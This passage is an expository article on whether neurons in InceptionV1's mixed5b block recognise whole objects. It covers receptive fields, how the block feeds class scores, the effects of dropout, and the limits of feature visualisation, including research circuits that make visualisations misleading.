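# Do neurons in the mixed5b block of InceptionV1 recognise whole objects?

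## The network, the block and the meaning of "complete object recogniser"

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues presented it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014) as their entry to that year's ImageNet challenge, where it set a new state of the art. It is now a small and old network, but researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, still study it because its abilities are impressive and it has few enough parts for a person to examine them one at a time.

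Mixed5b is a block of 1,024 learned filters at the end of InceptionV1, just before the category scores. If the network builds up objects in stages, from edges to shapes to parts, then neurons that recognise whole objects should appear in mixed5b, perhaps one for buses and another for dogs. Whether any of them do depends on the evidence, but also a good deal on what "recognise a whole object" means.

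### From pixels to mixed5b

The ImageNet challenge data contain about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Some classes are very similar, such as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, which Szegedy and colleagues use as an example. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) report in *SUMMIT* that InceptionV1 has a top-5 accuracy of 89.5%, meaning that the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones for about nine in ten photographs.

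Most of the network's computation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of learned weights. The network places the filter over one spot of the input, multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it, adds the products, and sets any negative total to zero. Repeating this across the input produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. Each map is called a channel, and a layer produces one channel for each of its filters.

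The word "neuron" is used in two ways. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthesising images that excite parts of this network, uses it for a channel's value at a single position. Hohman and colleagues use it for the whole channel, which is one filter applied at every position, and people who speak of "a dog neuron" usually mean this too. The question about mixed5b concerns neurons in this second sense. A neuron's activation is the non-negative number it outputs at one position.

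After a few ordinary layers, InceptionV1 consists mainly of nine inception blocks. Each block runs four branches in parallel on the same input. The first applies 1×1 filters, which cover a single position. The second uses 3×3 filters and the third 5×5 filters, which cover a neighbourhood. The fourth takes the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood and then applies 1×1 filters. The block stacks the four outputs. In mixed5b the branches contribute 384, 384, 128 and 128 neurons, each with one activation in every cell of a 7×7 grid.

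Mixed5b is the last convolutional block in InceptionV1, though people sometimes take it for an intermediate layer. After it, Szegedy and colleagues list only an average over the grid, dropout (which randomly switches values off during training), one linear layer with 1,000 outputs, and a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities.

Lucid, a software library for visualising neurons, names the blocks mixed3a to mixed5b, without an underscore, and follows the original paper's numbering. These names are easy to confuse with those in the TF-Slim code that TensorFlow (2016) published. Slim's Mixed_5b has 256 + 320 + 128 + 128 = 832 channels, the total for block 5a in the paper. The next block, Mixed_5c, has 1,024 and is the paper's 5b. The letters differ by one because Slim assigns the "a" of each stage to the pooling layer before it. The definition file for *Inception v3*, a later network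 of the same family, also has a Mixed_5b, but that is a different block well before the end of the network, which runs up to Mixed_7c.

Neuron numbers are even less consistent across copies of the network than block names. Training starts from random weights and does not fix the order of filters within a branch. Swapping two filters in a branch, along with the weights applied to their outputs, leaves the network's computation unchanged. Neuron 200 in one copy therefore need not match neuron 200 in a separately trained copy, and a finding about a numbered neuron applies only to the set of weights in which it was made. Several copies are in use, including Lucid's, Slim's, PyTorch's *googlenet* and the one behind MIT CSAIL's *googlenet imagenet.prototxt*. Their designs can also differ, as Slim has 3×3 filters where the paper has 5×5.

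### How much of the picture a neuron can see

A neuron can only recognise a whole bus if a whole bus fits into its view. *Size Matters* (2021) defines the receptive field of a layer as the area of the input that contains every pixel able to influence one position of the layer's output. (Szegedy and colleagues use the same phrase for the size of the input image, 224×224 pixels, which is another matter.) *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) sets out the standard way to calculate it, layer by layer:

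new r = old r + (k − 1) × old j

new j = old j × s

Here r is the width of the receptive field in pixels, j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions, k is the width of the filter and s is the number of positions it moves at each step. Both r and j start at 1. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 7×7 filters that move two pixels at a time, so r becomes 7 and j becomes 2. A 3×3 pooling step then moves two positions at a time, so r becomes 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 and j becomes 4. Repeating this calculation for the higher layers, along the widest branch in each block, gives the values in the last column below.

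| Block in the paper | Name in Lucid | Name in TF-Slim | Grid | Neurons | Largest receptive field, paper's design (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | mixed3a | Mixed_3b | 28×28 | 256 | 59 |
| 3b | mixed3b | Mixed_3c | 28×28 | 480 | 91 |
| 4a | mixed4a | Mixed_4b | 14×14 | 512 | 171 |
| 4b | mixed4b | Mixed_4c | 14×14 | 512 | 235 |
| 4c | mixed4c | Mixed_4d | 14×14 | 512 | 299 |
| 4d | mixed4d | Mixed_4e | 14×14 | 528 | 363 |
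| 4e | mixed4e | Mixed_4f | 14×14 | 832 | 427 |
| 5a | mixed5a | Mixed_5b | 7×7 | 832 | 587 |
| 5b | mixed5b | Mixed_5c | 7×7 | 1,024 | 715 |

The receptive field becomes larger than the image at mixed4b, and by mixed5b it is more than three times as wide. Even at the corner of the 7×7 grid, it covers the entire image. With Slim's smaller filters, the receptive field in the last block is 379 pixels wide. Receptive fields in mixed5b are therefore large enough to allow whole-object recognition.

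A receptive field large enough to contain a whole object does not show that a neuron uses all of it. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which covers deep convolutional networks in general, found that the influence of pixels falls off from the centre in a roughly Gaussian way, so only a fraction of the theoretical field matters in practice. A neuron whose theoretical field covers a whole bus may still be responding only to a patch of window.

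### Why finished objects seemed likely

In 2020 the online journal Distill opened Circuits, a collection of articles that would go through InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons one by one and try to understand each of them and the connections between them. In the original account of deep learning, every neuron combines features from the previous layer into something more abstract. Many researchers had grown sceptical of this account, but the Circuits project set out to take it literally and see how far it held.

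In *Zoom In*, the opening essay, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that the basic units of a network are understandable features, meaning single neurons or weighted combinations of them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can read as algorithms. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They offered only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, mostly about simple features such as curves.

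Their most striking examples came from further up the network, such as a mixed4c neuron that detects cars from windows above and wheels below, and a chain of neurons that combine features to detect a dog's head. A car detector in mixed4c raises the question of what neurons detect four blocks later, in mixed5b. Hohman and colleagues say it is commonly believed that later layers learn parts and objects.

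Still, this is extrapolation, and *Zoom In* gives a reason for caution. In the block after mixed4c, the network spreads the car over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The systematic catalogue from the same project, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, covers 1,056 neurons and stops at mixed3b. More recent work has not covered mixed5b either. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a block's activations as a few active directions out of a large learned set, to mixed4a through mixed4e.

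The appendix to *Feature Visualization* covers layers up to mixed5b. Its notes describe parts of objects in mixed4a and mixed4b, then more specific subjects such as animal snouts, turtle shells and traffic lights up to mixed5a. They describe mixed5b as "mostly nonsensical collages". That is a judgement about synthesised images, which can mislead, but it is reason enough not to assume that mixed5b neurons recognise whole objects.

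### Four criteria

Much of the disagreement about such neurons comes from imprecise terms. They are usually called "object detectors", and *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) used that term in studying three classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. But a neuron can be called an object detector if it responds mostly to one kind of object, whatever the reason. Olah and colleagues remark that people lack clear language to distinguish an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

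A complete object recogniser is a neuron that meets four criteria: sensitivity, specificity, configuration and causal role.

Sensitivity means that the neuron fires for nearly all buses, whether they are red or yellow, near or far, seen head-on or from the side, or half hidden behind a tree. A neuron that fires only for the yellow flank of a school bus is not sensitive in this sense, even if it does so reliably. Because an activation is a number, anyone who claims that a neuron is sensitive to buses has to state the threshold above which it counts as firing. A low threshold makes sensitivity easy to achieve but specificity hard.

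Specificity means that the neuron fires for little else. This is harder to achieve than it seems because very few images contain a bus. Suppose that three of ImageNet's thousand classes show buses and every class has the same number of photographs. If a neuron fires for 95% of the bus photographs and 1% of the others, only about 22% of the photographs it fires for would contain a bus. To raise that share to 90%, the neuron would have to fire for no more than about three in ten thousand of the other photographs.

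Many promising neurons could fail the configuration criterion, which requires a neuron to respond to the arrangement of an object's parts. For a bus, that means a long box with a row of windows along it and wheels underneath. A wheel, the texture of repeated panes, or a street of the kind where buses are often photographed should not be enough to activate the neuron. A neuron tuned to rows of panes might pass the first two criteria on ordinary photographs because few other things in the collection look like that. Detecting this requires testing the neuron on panes without a bus, or on pieces of a bus in the wrong places. Olah and colleagues raise the same possibility for dogs, suggesting that the network could have managed with neurons that respond to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

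A neuron has a causal role if the network's output depends on it. A neuron could track buses perfectly, and so recognise them in some sense, but have almost no effect on the classification because its weights into the class scores are close to zero. Removing one neuron may also change very little if ten neurons all respond to buses, even though the group matters a great deal. A test for causal role therefore has to report how much the bus scores change, not only whether the final label changes.

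Unaltered photographs are enough to test a neuron's sensitivity and specificity, but testing configuration requires altered images, and testing causal role requires altering the network. A gallery of photographs that strongly activate a neuron, the most common kind of evidence, only partly tests sensitivity and specificity, and doesn't test configuration or causal role.

### Objects and classes

Testing a neuron against ImageNet's class labels is not the same as testing whether it recognises an object, because the classes do not match kinds of object one to one. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for school buses, minibuses and trolleybuses but no class for buses in general, so a general bus neuron would have to respond to all three.

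The problem is worse for dogs, because ImageNet has about a hundred varieties of them, according to Olah and colleagues. A neuron that fires for every dog and nothing else would score badly against the class "Siberian husky". If each class has the same number of photographs, about 99% of the pictures that activate the neuron would have a different label. The fair comparison is with all the dog classes together, so someone has to decide which object the neuron is meant to detect before looking at the scores.

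The mismatch can also make a neuron look more like an object recogniser than it is. Hohman and colleagues found that InceptionV1's prediction of "tench", a yellow-brown fish, depends on an intermediate feature that they describe as hands holding fish. A neuron that responded to the hands could look like a tench neuron when tested on class labels, even if it responded little to a tench in a pond with no hands in view.

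### Doing the recognising and passing it on

Each mixed5b neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous block's outputs, and eight inception blocks have already processed the image by that point, so no mixed5b neuron recognises anything by itself. A neuron that met all four criteria might be detecting the bus by combining windows and wheels, or it might equally be passing on, with slight refinement, a bus that mixed5a had already detected.

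The design of the block limits which of these is possible. The 384 neurons of the 1×1 branch each take input from a single position of mixed5a's output, so they cannot compare the left side with the right. The 128 neurons of the pooling branch receive the largest values in a neighbourhood, but not the positions of those values. The weights of these 512 neurons, half of mixed5b, therefore cannot express a spatial arrangement, so if one of the neurons is sensitive to the layout of a bus, that layout was already encoded in its inputs.

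A neuron in mixed5b can be a complete object recogniser even if neurons in earlier blocks assemble the object, because the four criteria concern only how its activation relates to the picture and to the output. Removing the neuron doesn't show where the object is assembled, since the output would be disrupted whether the neuron did the assembling or only passed on the result. Finding the neurons that assemble the object requires tracing the weights back through the earlier blocks.

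## How mixed5b feeds the class scores

Between mixed5b and the class scores, the network only averages each neuron's activations over the 7×7 grid and computes one weighted sum per class. No other block connects to the output so simply, and anyone can look up the weight between a given mixed5b neuron and the class "school bus" in the trained network.

### Inside the four branches

The 3×3 and 5×5 branches do not apply their wide filters directly to mixed5a's output. In the design that Szegedy and colleagues describe, each of these branches starts with a layer of 1×1 filters that compresses mixed5a's 832 channels into far fewer. This saves computation, but it also limits the information available to the wide filters. Multiplying the number of channels by the number of cells under the filter gives the number of weights per neuron:

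| Branch | Channels available to the final filter | Cells it covers | Weights per neuron | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 832 | 1 | 832 | 384 |
| 3×3 | 192 | 9 | 1,728 | 384 |
| 5×5 | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 128 |
| Pooling | 832 (largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood) | 1 | 832 | 128 |

A neuron in the 5×5 branch can cover more than half of the grid, but it receives only 48 numbers from each cell. If the compression merges two of mixed5a's features into one number, the neuron cannot separate them. A neuron in the 1×1 branch receives all 832 channels, but from only one cell. So no neuron in mixed5b gets both the full detail of mixed5a and a wide view of the layout.

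All four branches pad the edges of their input so that their outputs have the same height and width, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)* explains. Stacking the outputs does not mix them, so neurons from different branches first combine in the class scores. This is true whether or not the branches specialise in different features, which is the subject of *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*.

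### From 49 positions to one number

The network next replaces each neuron's 49 activations with their average. If a neuron has an activation of 10 in four cells and zero in the other 45, its average is 40 ÷ 49, or about 0.82. A neuron with an activation of 10 in every cell has an average of 10, so with equal class weights it contributes about twelve times as much to a class score.

Averaging therefore favours responses that spread over the picture. A neuron that responds only in the cells around a bus will contribute less for a distant bus than for one that fills the frame, while a neuron that responds to tarmac may be active over most of the grid in both cases. Training can compensate by giving the bus neuron larger class weights, but those weights then apply to every photograph. Cells well away from the bus can also respond to it, so the number of active cells may not match the area of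 the bus.

Hohman and colleagues rank the importance of channels by their largest activation anywhere in the image, because a mean may "dampen" relevant channels. The maximum is a sensible way to find out whether a feature occurs at all, but the class scores depend on the mean. A neuron with an activation of 10 in only four cells has a maximum five times as high as one with an activation of 2 everywhere, but its average is less than half as high. A mixed5b channel can therefore look prominent in Hohman and colleagues' graphs and still contribute little to a class.

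The average also discards position, so the same activations produce the same average wherever they occur. The network may partly make up for this loss through mixed5b's weights. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) plotted the weights from mixed5a into mixed5b and found uniform horizontal stripes across the filters. A striped filter treats inputs above its centre differently from those below, but treats left and right alike. They hypothesise that the network learns these stripes to preserve spatial information that pooling would otherwise destroy.

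Petrov and colleagues tested this mainly on a simplified network. When they turned the training images by 90 degrees, the stripes became vertical, so the pattern comes from the photographs, not from a fault in training. When they removed the average and connected all 49 positions to the class scores, the stripes disappeared, although the final layer then had 49 times as many parameters and the network overfitted. They repeated both changes on InceptionV1, trained from scratch, with the same results. (Their figure for that experiment uses Slim's name for the block, mixed_5c.) Of the three standard networks they tried, only VGG19 kept its stripes after they removed the pooling.

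This slightly supports the idea that mixed5b neurons recognise whole objects. A filter that distinguishes above from below could detect windows over wheels, the sort of relation the configuration criterion requires, but it could equally detect sky over grass. A pattern that appears across most of a layer is also weak evidence about what any one neuron in it recognises.

### The logit formula

A single linear layer turns the 1,024 averages into logits, the scores that classes get before softmax:

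logit of class k = bias of class k + Σₙ (weight from neuron n to class k × average activation of neuron n)

The sum runs over all 1,024 neurons. With 1,000 classes, the layer has 1,024,000 weights and 1,000 biases. The formula is exact after training, with dropout off, because nothing nonlinear happens between mixed5b's activations and the logits. Setting a neuron to zero removes exactly its term from the score, but it takes an experiment to find out how much the classification changes.

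The same sum also splits by position. Each of the 49 cells contributes its activations times the class weights, divided by 49, so a 7×7 map can show exactly how much each cell adds to the score for "school bus". The map only suggests which pixels matter, though. A high value in the top-left cell may depend on something in the middle of the photograph, because that cell's receptive field covers the whole image.

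The number of output classes differs between copies of the network. PyTorch defines the last layer with 1,024 inputs and an adjustable number of classes. OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained networks, lists a TensorFlow copy with 1,001 outputs. Some versions of the later Inception v3 have 1,008, which a comment reposted in Lightrun's *Why choose num_classes=1008 when creating the model?* attributes to compatibility with an older system inside Google. If an extra class comes first in the list, every class number shifts by one, and a neuron that supports "school bus" will seem to support whichever class is next to it. Lucid's copy stores the logits under the name softmax2_pre_activation, and checking their number and the order of the labels before interpreting any weight helps avoid this error.

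### Reading a neuron's class weights

Each neuron has a row of 1,000 class weights. Activations are never negative, so the sign of a weight determines whether the neuron raises or lowers that class's logit. A neuron with a negative weight for "greenhouse" lowers the greenhouse logit whenever it is active and contributes nothing when its activation is zero.

Suppose a neuron has weights of 1.8 for school bus, 1.7 for trolleybus, 1.6 for minibus and −0.4 for greenhouse, and an average activation of 2 on some photograph. (These numbers are invented.) It adds 3.6 to the school bus logit and subtracts 0.8 from the greenhouse logit, widening the gap between them by 4.4. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, so the neuron multiplies the odds of school bus over greenhouse by e^4.4, or about 81. It multiplies the odds of school bus over minibus by only e^0.4, or about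 1.5. A general bus neuron's row of weights should look roughly like this, with high and fairly even values for all three bus classes. Other neurons would distinguish between the kinds of bus.

Because only differences between logits affect the probabilities, a weight means little without the rest of its row. Adding 5 to all 1,000 of a neuron's weights would raise every logit by the same amount and leave every probability unchanged. A weight of 0.5 can therefore count against a class if most other classes have a weight of 1. Subtracting the row's average from each weight makes these relative effects easier to see.

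Class weights are harder to compare between neurons. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its activations, and halving its class weights then leaves the class scores unchanged. A larger class weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger contribution. A better measure of a neuron's contribution is the class weight multiplied by the neuron's average activation on photographs of that class.

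Even a very tidy row would not show that a neuron recognises the object, because the row describes how the network uses the activation, not what causes it. The activation may come from something else in the picture, such as the hands in photographs of tench. The row is evidence about the neuron's causal role and is useful for forming hypotheses about the other three criteria.

### One bus neuron or three partial ones

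Suppose a mixed5b neuron responds only to school buses, its average activation on a bus photograph is 4, and its weight to the school bus class is 2. If we ignore the bias and all other neurons, the school bus logit is 4 × 2 = 8.

Three neurons that respond to rows of panes, wheels and yellow paint respectively could replace the dedicated bus neuron. On the same photograph their averages are 2, 1 and 1, and each has a weight of 2 to the school bus class, so the logit is (2 + 1 + 1) × 2 = 8. Softmax receives the same number in both cases, so a correct answer on the photograph is no evidence that a dedicated bus neuron exists.

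The three partial neurons can contribute to other classes too. Suppose the pane neuron and a fourth neuron, which responds to leaves, each have a weight of 2 to "greenhouse". A greenhouse photograph that averages 2 on both neurons gets a greenhouse logit of 8 and a school bus logit of 4. The bus photograph gets 8 for school bus and 4 for greenhouse. The network classifies both correctly without a neuron that recognises either object.

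This kind of sharing can fail when a scene contains the parts of an object but not the object itself. If a yellow taxi in front of a glass office block again gives averages of 2, 1 and 1 for panes, wheels and yellow paint, the school bus logit is again 8, although there is no bus. Averaging discards the positions of the panes and wheels, and the linear layer can only add up what remains. To avoid the mistake, the network needs either more neurons that lower the school bus score in such a scene, or neurons that respond to the arrangement itself, such as panes directly above wheels. So if the class scores depend on how an object's parts fit together, some of that information must already be present in mixed5b's activations, though it may be spread over several neurons and cover only part of the object.

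Mixed5b has enough neurons to dedicate one to each ImageNet class (1,024 neurons for 1,000 classes), but a linear layer can separate the classes with far fewer. In principle, two neurons would be enough. Suppose 1,000 directions are spaced evenly across a quarter of a circle, each class has two weights that point in its own direction, and every photograph produces a pair of averages pointing in the direction of its class. The right class then always gets the highest logit. This scheme is useless in practice because, with activations and weights of length 1, the right class's logit is only about a millionth higher than its neighbour's, and the slightest noise would reverse the order. More neurons allow wider margins between classes.

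InceptionV1 takes its averaging step from Network in Network, in which the last convolutional layer has one channel per class and that channel's average is the class's score. Szegedy and colleagues added a linear layer between the averages and the class scores, mainly to make the network easier to adapt to other sets of labels. With this layer, the neurons in mixed5b don't each have to represent one class.

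The closest evidence on how InceptionV1 encodes particular classes comes from mixed5a, one block earlier. Hohman and colleagues found that a few channels there are often among the most active for the strawberry class, while the drum class has many channels that are among the most active less often. They take this to mean that mixed5a already has specific strawberry detectors. The counts fit that reading, but they would fit a channel that detects red, seeded texture equally well. They do suggest that the encoding may differ from class to class.

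### Why dropout favours spreading the evidence

At each training step, dropout sets each average to zero with 40% probability, independently of the others, before the linear layer adds them up. Common implementations divide the surviving averages by 0.6, which keeps the expected logit the same. Szegedy and colleagues report that replacing fully connected layers with averaging improved top-1 accuracy by about 0.6%, but dropout remained essential.

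Dropout treats the two bus codes very differently. With the dedicated neuron, the network loses all its evidence for the bus in 40% of training steps. With three partial neurons, it loses everything only when all three drop out at once, which happens in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of steps. More generally, for a dropout rate p:

variance of the logit = p ÷ (1 − p) × Σₙ (weight × average activation)²

The dedicated neuron contributes 8, so the variance is 0.667 × 64 = 42.7 and the standard deviation is about 6.5. The partial neurons contribute 4, 2 and 2, so the variance is 0.667 × (16 + 4 + 4) = 16 and the standard deviation is 4. Splitting the same total among more neurons reduces the standard deviation further.

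This variation raises the average loss, which training minimises. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, and it grows much faster when the right class's logit falls than it shrinks when that logit rises. Suppose the only rival class has a fixed logit of 4. Without dropout, both codes have a loss of about 0.02. With dropout, the average loss is about 1.61 for the dedicated neuron and 0.48 for the three partial ones. Training will therefore tend to move weight away from a single neuron if others can provide some of the evidence.

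This argument is theoretical and doesn't rest on measurements of the weights in mixed5b. Its strength also depends on which copy of the network is used. PyTorch's code lets users set the dropout rate, and at 20% the factor in front of the sum falls from 0.67 to 0.25.

Dropout penalises reliance on one neuron, but that does not rule out neurons that recognise whole objects. Three neurons that each recognise a whole school bus would avoid the penalty as well as detectors for panes, wheels and paint. The network is unlikely to do this for every class, because the block has 1,024 neurons for 1,000 classes, too few for each class to have several of its own. If most classes rely on several neurons, many neurons must serve more than one class, as a general bus or dog neuron would. The design of the output layer therefore makes it improbable that each ImageNet class has a neuron of its own, but still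 allows neurons that recognise broader kinds of object.

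## What feature visualisations of mixed5b show, and how far they can be trusted

The design of the output layer allows for bus neurons and dog neurons in mixed5b, but we have to examine the neurons themselves to find out whether any exist. One way to do this is activation maximisation, in which a program searches for the image that activates a neuron most strongly. The resulting image is called a feature visualisation, and for a neuron that recognises whole buses, it would ideally show a bus.

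The published visualisations of mixed5b mostly show merged fragments of several things. This could be because few of its neurons recognise whole objects, but the method used to make the images can also produce fragments when a neuron responds best to a whole object.

### How the program makes an image

Training changes a network's weights to suit the photographs. Activation maximisation leaves the weights alone and changes the image. The program starts from random noise, runs it through InceptionV1 as far as mixed5b, and computes the gradient, which gives, for every colour value of every pixel, how much the neuron's activation would rise if that value rose slightly. It then moves all the values a little in the direction that helps:

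new image = old image + step size × gradient of the objective

The images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 of these steps.

The objective is the number that the program is designed to increase. The position objective is the neuron's activation in a single cell of the grid. The channel objective is, in practice, the neuron's average activation across all the cells, of which mixed5b has 49. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* were made with the channel objective.

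The choice of objective matters a great deal in mixed5b but hardly at all in an early block, where each neuron responds to a small patch and the channel objective tiles the image with copies of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a picture of one bus gives a mixed5b neuron an activation of 10 in nine cells and zero in the rest, for an average of 90 ÷ 49, or about 1.8. A picture crammed with overlapping bus fronts, windows and wheels might give only 5 in each cell, but its average is 5. The channel objective leads to the crammed picture, although the neuron's highest activation is twice as high for the single bus, so even a good bus neuron might produce a collage. However, the average also feeds into the class scores, so the crammed picture does show what would make the neuron contribute most to a logit.

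Plain gradient ascent mostly fills the image with noise, in fine patterns that mean nothing to a person but strongly activate the neuron. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time seem to be part of the cause, since both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

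To suppress the noise, the program represents the image as a sum of waves (its Fourier components) and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of adjusting pixels directly. Long waves form large areas of light and dark, while short waves form edges and grain. The program scales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy. It also recombines red, green and blue, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs, into three uncorrelated colour values. These steps change which of many local peaks the ascent is likely to reach, and the resulting images look very different, even though the highest-scoring image stays the same.

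The program also disturbs the image before every step. It shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. This prevents the program from settling on a pattern that activates the neuron only when it lines up exactly with the pixels. But the disturbances are much smaller than the differences between real photographs of buses, so the resulting visualisation is no evidence that the neuron responds to buses at other sizes or from other angles.

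One run gives one image, which may show only one of the things a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* therefore makes several images at once and adds a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each image, the program computes a table called a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of neurons in a layer:

entry for neurons i and j = Σ over positions (activation of i × activation of j)

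An entry in an image's table is high if the two neurons it compares are active in the same places. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the images' tables, so it rises as the tables become less alike.

The diversity term can correct a wrong first impression. For one neuron in mixed4a, a single visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the diversity term was added, some images had no eyes, so fur texture became the better description. Dataset examples (real photographs sorted by how strongly they activate the neuron) were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. However, pushing the images to differ can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes.

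The diversity term rewards new combinations of features but does not directly reward new arrangements of them. Each entry in the table sums over positions, so moving the same activations to other cells leaves the table unchanged. The term therefore does not directly favour an image with the wheels above the windows, which is needed to test the configuration criterion for whole objects.

### From palm trees to collages

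The appendix to *Feature Visualization* recommends mixed4c as the most rewarding place to start, with neurons for palm trees, wheels, houses and dogs on leashes. Mixed4d has neurons for snake heads, primates and restaurant dishes, and it is the first layer where the appendix mentions neurons that react to several unrelated things. In mixed4e, many neurons distinguish between animal species, while others respond to two subjects that look alike, such as sombreros and satellite dishes. A neuron for turtle shells also responds to fretted instruments.

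According to the appendix, visualisations of mixed5a are harder to interpret, but their subjects are often still quite specific, such as candles, balls and brass instruments. It describes those of mixed5b as "mostly nonsensical collages". A viewer may still identify specific subjects in them, usually with the help of diverse visualisations and dataset examples, but the neurons no longer seem to correspond to particularly meaningful ideas.

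This is the most direct published verdict on mixed5b, but it is only three informal sentences long. They don't define a meaningful idea or give the number of exceptions, and they report the impressions of people who knew which layer they were looking at. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues did find exceptions for *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They wanted one interpretable neuron from the pooling branch of every block, and because the appendix highlighted none for mixed5a or mixed5b, they chose their own.

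Still, the comments come from people who had looked at a great many of these images. They report that recognisable objects are clearest in the middle of the network and become less clear towards the end, which is not what the simple account in which layers detect edges, then parts, then objects would predict.

### Explaining a collage

A neuron may respond to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* gives a clear example, a neuron in mixed4e whose diverse images show cats, foxes and cars. If most neurons in mixed5b are like this, then most of them fail the specificity criterion.

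Alternatively, the neuron may respond to one kind of object that looks very different from case to case. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call these appearances facets. A neuron for grocery stores has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shop front seen from the car park. If the program combines both in one image, the result is a jumble, even though the neuron may detect grocery stores very well.

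The collages may instead come from the visualisation method. The channel objective tends to produce crowded images, and the gradient ascent, which passes its gradient back through nine inception blocks, may get stuck at a poor local maximum. If so, we can learn little about the neuron from a collage.

Nguyen and colleagues separated facets using a variant of AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier. For a class such as "bell pepper", they described each of roughly 1,300 training photographs by its activations in the last hidden layer. They placed the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started the ascent from that blurred average instead of from noise. For bell peppers, this produced separate images of a single red pepper, several yellow ones, and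 green ones on the plant.

For a hidden neuron, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated it most. In the two layers before the class scores, many visualisations still seemed to blend different objects. One looked like a scuba diver crossed with a turtle. The photographs that most activated that neuron included divers and turtles, but also whales and sharks, so the researchers suggested that it might detect "something underwater". They could not tell whether the neuron responded to a mixture or the clustering had failed to separate its facets, even after using two other methods to trace the activation back to the pixels. In another case, they started the optimisation from an image of a photocopier and from one of a truck, and both runs ended at a yellow dog.

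In AlexNet, the layer just before the output gives blended images, while the output layer gives much purer ones, with a recognisable object for each class. InceptionV1 shows a similar pattern. This is consistent with a linear output layer, which can combine neurons that each contribute to several classes into a clear score for each class. The comparison is loose, because these AlexNet layers are fully connected, while mixed5b is convolutional.

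For a given mixed5b neuron, the explanations make different predictions:

| Evidence | Unrelated things | Facets of one object | Faulty images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that activate the neuron | Several unrelated subjects | One kind of object in several forms | One kind of object, often in similar views |
| Visualisation started from each cluster of photographs | A clear but different subject for each cluster | A different view of the same object for each cluster | Still a collage |
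| Class weights | High for unrelated classes | High for related classes | High for related classes |
| Position objective instead of channel objective | One of the subjects, or a blend | One of the views, or a blend | Possibly a single clear object |

Most of the evidence here comes from the photographs. They should come from the whole range of activations, because a neuron that responds most strongly to buses, and 60% as strongly to greenhouses, may have only buses among the hundred photographs that activate it most. More than one explanation can also be true of the same neuron.

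A clear image from a cluster would not prove that the neuron responds to a whole object, because the method itself may produce a single, tidy object. Starting from an average of bus photographs gives the program a rough bus to build on. Nguyen and colleagues also introduced a form of regularisation, a constraint that makes the images look more natural. They designed it to update the centre of the image more than the edges, so that one central object appears instead of repeated fragments.

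### A circuit that swaps the pictures

Choosing between the three explanations assumes that a neuron's visualisation is related to how the neuron responds to photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can lack this relation and still classify photographs almost normally.

They modified InceptionV1's last layer, where each unit stands for one class. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to donuts. They added a small classifier that inspects the input image and outputs 1 if it is a photograph and 0 if it is a synthetic image. A new unit then combines the three:

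output = max(0, donut − k × c) + max(0, feather + k × c − k)

Here "donut" and "feather" are the activations of the two original units, c is the classifier's output, and k is a constant at least as large as either activation. For a photograph, c is 1, so the first term is zero and the second equals the feather activation. For a synthetic image, c is 0, so the first term equals the donut activation and the second is zero. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a donut.

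The trick depends on telling the two kinds of image apart, which is easy because the ascent starts from noise and never produces anything resembling a photograph. The classifier labelled 99.49% of held-out images correctly. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, so that each one showed the visualisation of a different class. The network's top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, and its top-5 accuracy from 88.858% to 88.330%. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa by changing the circuit slightly.

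Geirhos and colleagues achieved something similar without a classifier in ResNet-50, a later network. Visualisations usually drive units to much higher activations than any photograph does, so the researchers added filters that stay inactive until an activation exceeds the highest level reached by photographs. This made all 512 units in an intermediate layer produce nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

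There is no reason to suspect that the standard copies of InceptionV1 contain such circuits. The experiments show only that a unit's response to synthetic images can be independent of its response to photographs. The ResNet-50 manipulation exploits a gap in the ordinary network, since a visualisation shows what a unit does at activations that real photographs never produce.

### Do visualisations and photographs activate the same neurons?

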